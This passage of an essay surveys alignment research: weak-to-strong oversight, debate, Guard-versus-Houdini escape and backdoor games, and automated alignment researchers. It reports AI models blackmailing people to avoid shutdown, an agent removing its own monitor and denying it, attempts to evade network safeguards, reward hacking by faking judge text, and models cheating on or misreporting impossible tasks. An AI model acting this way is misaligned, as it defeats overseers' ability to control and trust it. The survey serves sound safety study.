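The steps after the image networks did build on one another, though the techniques that lasted were seldom the ones their inventors had expected to last. Researchers stopped using the single neuron as the unit for language models, and DeepMind's team gave up on listing every feature. Researchers kept the idea that a concept is a direction in the activations, the practice of changing a feature to test its label, and the auditing game. Kwa can fairly count this as progress, but it gives less support to his claim about level 7, because complete understanding was the part of the programme that would have made hidden deception a problem that more work could solve, and that part has advanced the least.

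Much of Hubinger's tree also remains untouched. In 2022 he could find almost no work on level 3, where tools have to stay accurate even after developers train a model to satisfy them. Researchers have mostly used probes, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens to inspect finished models. Proposals to steer a model as it learns, such as Goodfire's, depend heavily on level 3, because training might hide the fault from the tool instead of removing it. Hubinger suggested an experiment that needs no advanced AI. Researchers could take a measure that identifies parts of a network that copy text, train a small network until every part scores as a copier, and check whether the network actually only copies.

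Other questions are harder to study in advance. In the thread under *The case for stopping AI safety research*, one commenter suggested working on the alignment problems that appear only in more powerful systems, and another asked how anyone could do that before such systems existed. One such question is whether concepts become alien above human level, as Olah guesses. Neural networks already play chess far better than people do, so researchers could test part of his guess on them, but nothing in chess rewards a program for deceiving people about its moves.

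Researchers can also deliberately build models that deceive, an approach DeepMind's team listed among its new interests in 2025. Tests on these models will be more informative when the tools fail. If a tool can't find deception that researchers planted themselves, in a model that hides it clumsily, they have little reason to expect it to work on a superintelligence. Success wouldn't show how the tool would do against a model that is better at hiding than any they can build.

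## Oversight: do methods tested on weak systems hold for stronger ones?

Nobody can yet test whether people could oversee a superintelligence, but researchers can measure how well a weak judge oversees a stronger system. They can do this because a chatbot can already answer more medical questions than most of its users, and a large AI model can answer more questions than a small one. These experiments are a deliberate attempt to create the kind of easier, related problem that Kwa described. Researchers have run enough of them since 2022 to give some idea of whether the methods keep working as the gap in ability between judge and system grows.

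### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed an experiment known as sandwiching, which uses an AI model that knows more about a task than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the result only at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on plenty of outdated and false claims. People with no medical training could question it in many ways and accept only the answers it gives consistently. Doctors would then grade those answers. If they found serious mistakes, the researchers would change the method and try again.

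The goal is a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, because nobody could check a superintelligence's answers the way the doctors check a current model's. In effect, sandwiching lets people practice for Yudkowsky's first critical try in a setting where failure isn't fatal.

Bowman's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers marked the answers with existing answer keys instead of recruiting experts. One group answered exam questions, many on specialist subjects. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, too little time to read it in full. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. They also scored up to 36 points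 higher than they had unaided.

These results come from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, scoring 84% on the exam questions against 57% for the others, and 89% on the stories against 49%. Excluding them was reasonable because the design needs participants who know less than the model. But it also needs experts who know more than the model, and they become harder to find each time AI improves. The chatbot was also only unreliable and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

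*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. A non-expert describes a program in ordinary language and an AI system develops it. The researchers want the result to match the person's intentions nearly as well as it would under an expert's supervision. They don't judge the finished program, because reviewing a large one takes expertise and it is easy to confuse a coding mistake with a misunderstanding of what the person wanted.

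### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the non-experts with a small AI model. This made experiments faster and allowed much wider gaps in ability, since their largest model was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The team trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, which included some mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers.

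They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60%. The large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's labels and 90% after learning from correct answers. Learning from the small model's labels recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% would mean that the large model did no better than the small one, and 100% would mean that it did as well as it does after learning from correct answers.

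A student can do better than its teacher because it already knows a great deal from reading text and only needs the teacher's labels to learn which of its abilities to use. A fluent French speaker given a phrasebook full of misprints will understand that the answers should be in French and will probably not copy the misprints. But training also rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher. With unlimited examples, it should learn to reproduce all the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, and the PGR would be zero.

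The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | PGR with simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and up to 40% or more across small gaps | Training models of intermediate size along the way |
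| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels, though most of the gap remained |

No method worked in every setting. On the language questions, rewarding confidence raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap was widest, but did slightly worse than simple training when the student was small. Using intermediate models helped in chess, where the PGR fell as students grew larger, but helped very little with language and not at all with preferences.

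The preference task, which most resembles how companies train chatbots, had the worst results. Developers often train a separate model to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions as rewards. Burns and colleagues concluded that this kind of training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They were still encouraged, because students nearly always outperformed their teachers and simple changes could help a lot.

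They also described two ways in which their experiment is easier than the real problem. First, a superhuman model will probably know a lot about how people think, so it could learn to predict what a human supervisor would say instead of giving its own best answer. The large models in the experiment had little reason to know how a small model makes mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. That result is encouraging, but it may not hold when the teachers are human.

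Second, the large models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, so a few poor labels may have been enough to bring out the ability. No such text will exist for superhuman work. Burns and colleagues added that superhuman models might learn quite differently from today's models.

To calculate a PGR, researchers also need correct answers to train and test the strong model on. Once no one can supply those answers, researchers could still use the method, but they couldn't measure how well it had worked.

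### Better scores on small models

By 2026, researchers could recover nearly the whole gap in some experiments. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was right. The student then learned only from the labels that the network scored as most likely to be right, which filtered out many of the teacher's mistakes.

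In one test, the teacher answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and a student 13 times larger answered 73.8% before any extra training. Learning from a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7%. Learning from the trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, and learning from correct labels raised it to 81.2%. The trusted labels produced 96% of the improvement that correct labels did.

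That figure measures improvement from the student's own starting point. By the original formula, the student would have had a PGR of 81% before the teacher taught it anything, because it was already much better than the teacher. A high PGR can therefore come mostly from what the student could already do, so readers need to see the three scores used to calculate it.

The filter needs some correct labels, but these can come from easier or better-studied problems. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions could usually judge labels for another, and one trained on fairly easy maths problems worked on harder ones. The networks were less accurate when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The filter shows that an easier problem can help with a harder one, but only when the two are quite similar.

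Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a more direct test of transfer. AI agents searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels. On a set of chat tasks, they reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had spent a week improving earlier methods. On maths and coding tasks the agents had not used in their search, the best method recovered 94% and 47% of the gap, respectively. The second-best method also worked on maths but lowered performance on coding.

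Both models in that experiment were small. When the researchers applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks this might be because it tested only one idea and used simple scoring. Even so, someone who had seen only the 97% result would have expected a much better outcome.

Another set of methods carried over more successfully. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that training developed by agents to reduce ten known faults, including deceiving and flattering people, still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the tests, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training of the released version.

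*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its tests only approximate how a model behaves in use. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because Hubinger is most worried about what models will learn from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

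### How oversight changes with the gap

Most of these experiments test a method at only one or two sizes of capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly success falls as the gap widens. They had many pairs of AI models play games in which one model, the Guard, oversees and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat the oversight.

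They scored the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and a 9% chance when Houdini is 400 points ahead. Each model also had a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers could then work out how much a given gain in general ability improves a model's play in each role.

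These are their estimates for a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability than the first Guard:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

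The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The trend in that game was more encouraging, since more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the Houdini gained more from extra ability than the Guard did, because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

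All four estimates already allow for several steps, with each Guard overseeing a slightly stronger model that becomes the next Guard. Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role, and that a Guard scores 400 points higher than an equally capable Houdini. A Guard overseeing a system with 400 more points of general ability in one step then has a 50% chance of success. With one intermediate model, each step has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three intermediate models, the chance that all four steps succeed is 52%.

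If the game favours neither side, crossing the same gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time, and in two steps only 6%. Splitting a gap into smaller steps therefore doesn't always help, which matters especially for the view that each generation of AI only has to make the next one trustworthy. Even if every step were 95% reliable, a chain of ten would fail about 40% of the time.

These numbers are not estimates of the chance of losing control of a real superintelligence. The models were playing assigned roles, and an AI that can describe an escape convincingly may be unable to carry it out. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the trends would continue in straight lines and that each step was independent, which would be false if a fault passed from one generation to the next.

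### Debate as a training method

The poor debate figure came from models that had not practised against one another. In debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it often did no better than a judge answering alone.

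In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on debate as part of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on maths problems, with a less capable model as the judge. A model trained this way may start to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. In one version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution first and earned a reward when the judge rejected it.

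Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat by adding text made to look like it came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. The judge's approval kept rising while the number of correct solutions fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of what it had learned. This helps in practice because developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

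The model's peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one. It reached 77.3% when trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of a 4.7-point gap. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it was only moderately weaker than the model it was judging.

The critic also cheated. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the other player of misreading the problem. Giving the first player a second turn partly compensated for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless someone limits what they can do. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake, and subtle mistakes will probably matter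 more as the work becomes harder.

Other results suggest that debate helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), it helped with three of five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI systems worked through their disagreements step by step instead of competing. For one pair of models, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% compared with debate but lowered those of two stronger judges.

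Most of these experiments use an AI model in place of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both human and AI judges. The human judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as mirror life, and about half of them began with a false belief about it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not improve when a single AI system argued for one answer.

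Debate helped some AI judges but not others. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could have been due to chance. Most AI judges showed no gain comparable to that of human judges. A small model may therefore be a poor substitute for a person in this research, and a method that fails with AI judges might still help people.

After a debate, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise they found, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

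### The alignment of released models

AI companies also have to keep their released models aligned as each generation becomes more capable. Their record provides less controlled evidence than an experiment, but it covers much stronger systems.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reviewed this record in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025, he had been nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues, because companies were using much more reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models would blackmail people who planned to shut them down.

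Anthropic measures such behaviour mainly through automated auditing. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario, for example one in which people will shut down the model being tested unless it harms someone. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave over several exchanges, and another AI model scores what happened. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best available.

On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful such as blackmail, fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Anthropic had added training examples and exercises aimed at that fault. For Leike, the main lesson was that simple measures like these work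 very well.

If the models recognised that they were being tested, they could have looked better behaved than they were. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed that data. The finished model was less aware of tests and better behaved, so Leike thinks this problem explains only a small part of the improvement.

If researchers see no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Training aimed at a particular fault may also remove it only in the situations that the developers thought of. An AI auditor might miss the situations they overlooked, especially if it comes from the same company and was trained on similar data.

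Leike thinks that developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of difficult tasks with no clear right answer, such as judging the quality of research. It made little progress, and the team doesn't know why. Leike's best guess is that the tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from careful reasoning, so its methods didn't help. He hopes to build AI systems that can work out the harder problem themselves.

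Developers' reports later in 2026 fit this picture. In February Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.5, though some kinds of misbehaviour had increased. In July it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on the automated audit. Monitoring of staff use caught the model trying to get around network restrictions or other safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The model was apparently trying to finish its assigned task rather than pursue a separate goal. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 10,000 attempts in every 100 million responses.

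A model can also do well on an audit and still be more dangerous than earlier ones. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company described that model in April as its best-aligned by a significant margin, but also as probably its greatest alignment risk. It misbehaved less often than earlier models, but could do more harm when it did. OpenAI likewise held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not safe enough to release, even after a year of improving scores across the industry. All of these checks will become less reliable if models' written reasoning becomes harder for people to follow.

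### How researchers read the record

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current methods will be enough, partly because language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, whereas in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand those values.

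In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress. Current models were more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using trusted, weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

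Ryan Greenblatt also told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but he thinks many things will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. He and Dalrymple may not disagree much about the evidence so far. Each has to guess how far that evidence extends, and the published experiments either cover fairly small gaps or show very mixed results when the gap is large.

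Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data. As a hypothetical example of his point, if models misbehaved half as often each year, but people used them for work that put three times as much at risk each year, the expected harm would still grow by 50% a year.

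Barak did see it as a very good sign that alignment has continued to improve, even though he believes models have arguably already passed the point where human supervision alone can keep them safe. This is possible because developers can use AI models to monitor other models, which works only while the models don't secretly plan against people or cover for one another. He had seen no significant sign of either, and thought there was reason to hope it would stay that way. If models did start to scheme, he warned, developers would find it hard even to measure how aligned they were. The OpenAI agent removed its own monitor in October and then denied it. This one case does not show that models have begun to scheme, but more behaviour of that kind would take away Barak's reason for optimism.

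## Letting AI systems do the remaining research

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but that his team doesn't have to do it directly. The team only has to build a model that is as good at alignment research as its own members, and aligned well enough for them to trust it with the work. He hopes that model will then figure out how to align its successors, in which case present-day methods would only have to work until it takes over the research.

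### Leike's plan

Leike thinks people can supervise a human-level AI researcher because it would be working in their own field, where they can read and understand what it does. He also argues that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, an equally capable model could too. This second argument won't persuade anyone who thinks people could never have done it.

He thinks the change will be gradual, because much of it has already happened. During 2025, Claude took over almost all of the team's coding and most of the work of reading transcripts of other models' behaviour. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet have also passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. If 75 to 90 people with the assistants could do the work of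 100 without them, the assistants made each person 11–33% more productive, which is a large gain but still far from replacing the researchers.

Models are weaker at what researchers call taste, the judgement about which questions are worth asking and what a result means. Leike admits that automated alignment research is itself a hard task with no clear right answer, the kind on which his team made little progress in 2025. He suggests that researchers could start with areas that already have a score, such as the performance gap recovered. They could also let models try many ideas and keep the best, or have models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would expose lucky results, but it wouldn't reveal that an experiment measures the wrong thing.

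### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* works out a similar plan in more detail. The target is an AI system that matches the best human researchers. Carlsmith uses Leike's name for it, an "alignment MVP", from "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version that is good enough to use. He once judged the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence by themselves, but now thinks this was the wrong question. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and probably much easier, so people might manage the first even if they could never manage the second unaided. They could keep checking the system's work after building it.

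The plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how they do this:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Compare it with experiments, or check the proof | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
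| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Making the overall case that a system is safe |

People have a good record of judging normal science but a much worse one with conceptual research, where philosophers and forecasters of the distant future still disagree about basic questions. The categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

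Carlsmith proposes to automate the checkable research first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, and string theorists would know whether they had succeeded. Researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a debate between AI systems helps those people notice them. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances they can't test. He expects the MVP itself to need such advances later, on the way to superintelligence.

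A reader objected that ordinary science is also full of conceptual work. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. The reader believed they differed because one experiment had measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, which is not the same as being reabsorbed. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers, so collecting more data would not be enough to reveal the mistake.

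Carlsmith replied that once someone has suggested this explanation, other people can test it, so it still counts as normal science. The reader accepted the definition but pointed out that, while people can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing something, they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought that, at least with systems that aren't deliberately holding anything back, this problem would be no worse in alignment than in other sciences, where companies will have good commercial reasons to solve it. He conceded that a mistake would be more serious in alignment, because a team that wrongly concludes a system is safe may not get another chance, whereas a team that misjudges a new way to make AI more capable loses a training run and can try again.

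### One generation at a time

An alignment MVP would still be far weaker than a superintelligence. Optimists expect to get there in steps, with each aligned system helping people align a slightly more capable one. The critic who answered Hubinger's November 2025 essay compared this to mathematical induction, which involves proving that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any number, it is true of the next. The critic treated Claude 3 Opus as the first aligned system and cited the sandwiching experiments as evidence that each step works. A new model is also less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor could help shape the new model's values while the new model is still easy to judge.

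Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and thought it had a reasonable chance of working, but he said Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing its models directly. The sandwiching experiments are also weak evidence for the general step, because the best-known one was small.

Unlike the steps of a mathematical induction, each step here would only be probable. If ten independent steps each succeed with probability p, all ten succeed with probability p¹⁰, which is about 60% when p is 95% and about 90% when p is 99%. For a 99% chance overall, each step would have to be 99.9% reliable, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that by testing.

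Correcting failures would improve these odds. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, but people notice and repair four out of five failures before moving on. Each step then has only a 1% chance of going wrong permanently, and the chance of completing all ten rises from about 60% to about 90%. That repair rate might be realistic for obvious faults, but it would be much too high an estimate for a system that hides its misalignment and sabotages the research on its successor.

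A system might also correct its own misalignment. In a comment on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader imagined a model that is slightly misaligned but wants to be aligned, and treats its faults as bad habits to break. Another replied that such a model would correct its mistakes by its own standard. If its developers wanted it to value human flourishing but training gave it a subtly different value, it would get better at pursuing the wrong value and would resist attempts to change it.

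The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they could have a common cause. If the 5% is the chance that one assumption behind all ten steps is false, the steps succeed or fail together, and the chance that they all succeed is 95%. Shared errors therefore make a long chain more reliable than the calculation suggests, but they make checking less reliable. If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of serious flaws, fewer than 1% of those flaws get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one model and all miss the same flaws, 20% do.

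### Is the gap between models growing?

The reliability of each step depends on how far ahead the new system is. Hubinger claimed that this gap keeps growing, citing exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete and in AI companies' revenue.

The commenter who had worked on a capability index proposed defining the gap as how often a new model gives a better answer than the previous one. This is roughly what a difference in Elo scores measures. A model 50 points ahead of its predecessor wins about 57% of comparisons, whether the two scores are 1,000 and 1,050 or 1,400 and 1,450. The commenter had the impression that the top scores on Chatbot Arena had risen by similar amounts each year, with smaller gains per release because releases had become more frequent. The index had also risen in a straight line over time, although its designers calculate it without release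 dates. The commenter expected both to rise faster eventually, once AI systems were doing much of the work of improving AI.

The commenter thought that even task lengths could be consistent with a constant gap. Suppose one model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and its successor completes two-hour tasks half the time. If someone splits a two-hour task into two one-hour parts, the older model will complete both parts a quarter of the time, so the newer model is twice as likely to succeed. The same is true of the next pair of models, which succeed half the time at two-hour and four-hour tasks respectively. Hubinger doubted that people could always split up the task that matters here, overseeing a system smarter than the overseer.

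Choosing between hours and doublings cannot settle this argument, because both scales describe the same models and rank them in the same order. Someone who prefers one scale needs a reason to think that oversight is equally hard across equal distances on it, and task length, revenue and Elo scores were not designed to show that.

Researchers could measure the difficulty of oversight directly by planting a serious flaw in each of 100 research reports by the newest model, then asking its predecessor, working with people, to find the flaws. If the reviewers found 90 flaws in each of three successive generations, the gap would not be growing in the way that matters for the plan, even if task lengths had doubled each time. If they found 90, then 75, then 50, it would be growing, even if the index rose in a straight line. These counts don't depend on the scale used to measure capabilities. The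 games between Guards and Houdinis were an early attempt at this kind of measurement, and their results varied widely. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the mistakes a model makes on its own, so the counts would probably overstate how well oversight works.

### Flawed research that passes review

Wentworth expects this review to fail even if no AI system is trying to cause harm. He thinks the systems will produce plausible but flawed alignment research, and reviewers will approve it because they don't understand the problem well enough to see the flaws. Greenblatt answered that people can judge the researcher as well as the output.

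Carlsmith explains how the two kinds of judgement work together. A manager may be able to find the bugs a programmer leaves by accident but not the ones a programmer deliberately hides. The manager's review is good enough if there is also good reason to believe the programmer is honest. With AI systems, some evidence of honesty could come from testing how behaviour carries over to harder tasks. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the easier level and test it on the harder one. The result gives them some idea of how the model will behave at a third level, where they can't check the answers. Better interpretability would also help by showing whether a model is trying to do good work.

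Greenblatt's answer is a good reply to the claim that people can only read the output and hope. But an honest researcher can still be wrong, and Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such errors alone could lead to disaster. They imagine a series of AI systems in which each helps to estimate the probability that the next is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They assume that none of the systems sabotages the work, and that developers would notice if the systems had failed to find a solution. The remaining danger is that everyone sincerely believes an estimate that is badly wrong.

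They give several reasons why mistakes by AI researchers may be harder to find than mistakes by people:

- Training rewards a system for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones those judges overlook.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested what is going on.
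- AI systems can produce far more research than people can read carefully.
- The argument that a superintelligence is safe may eventually rely on ideas that no person can follow.

Physics made progress despite long-lasting mistakes, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, because experiments eventually exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, since the experiment that exposed a mistake might be the release of a misaligned system.

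Developers' own tests show that current models sometimes misrepresent their work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on programming tasks that were impossible to complete, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can easily catch these lies because they know the work couldn't be done. But an AI doing alignment research may also have to report that a problem has no solution yet, and reviewers won't know whether to believe it if it claims success instead.

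### When the evidence shares a mistake

Research can also mislead even when every paper is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI system that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is safe. Suppose developers start with a 20% chance that the next system is misaligned, and each paper's result is twice as likely for an aligned system as for a misaligned one. If the papers are independent, the ten results together reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But they may all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers provide no evidence about alignment in that case, the chance of misalignment is about 2%, more than 80 times as high.

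A reader of Leike's essay thought that mistakes shared by every copy of a model were a more serious obstacle than whether models have good research taste. The reader argued that human science is reliable largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model did most of the research in a field, nobody in it would be well placed to notice a mistake they all make. It would also be hard to have people check only the parts that need judgement, because all of them do. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention.

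Using models from several companies would help somewhat, though those models learn from much of the same text. Human reviewers also share biases, but the problem would be worse with AI because a single model could do more of a field's research than any group of people ever has.

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens objects more broadly that the plan applies untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, and that everyone dies if it fails. He adds that people can't yet tell whether the plan is working, and that this will get harder as they hand over more of the work. One commenter replied that most of the plan's supporters know about these difficulties. The commenter said that most people who work on alignment would call the risk unacceptably high, but that this is very different from thinking the plan will probably fail. The reply is fair,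 but it only answers the charge that the plan is hopeless. Researchers have since begun to try the methods, so Dickens's point that they are untried is now a little less true.

### Automated researchers and ten known faults

The first trials gave AI agents problems with a clear score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced faults such as flattery and political bias in language models with little human help. In April, Anthropic reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels, at a cost of about $18,000. Some cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to pick that answer. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the result.

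*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), describes the largest trial so far. It covered ten faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, power seeking and revealing private information. For each fault, AI agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use the test questions.

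A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. If a perfect score is 1, the score for each test was

(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

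The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their top methods also improved on the original models in tests the agents had never seen. When the researchers had agents work towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over. The agents needed people to supply several good measures of the same fault.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods to compare with the agents' methods. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had published on the fault in question. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4.

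This comparison favours the agents in several ways. The agents could test and revise their ideas many times, while the people could do neither. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had almost nothing to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was.

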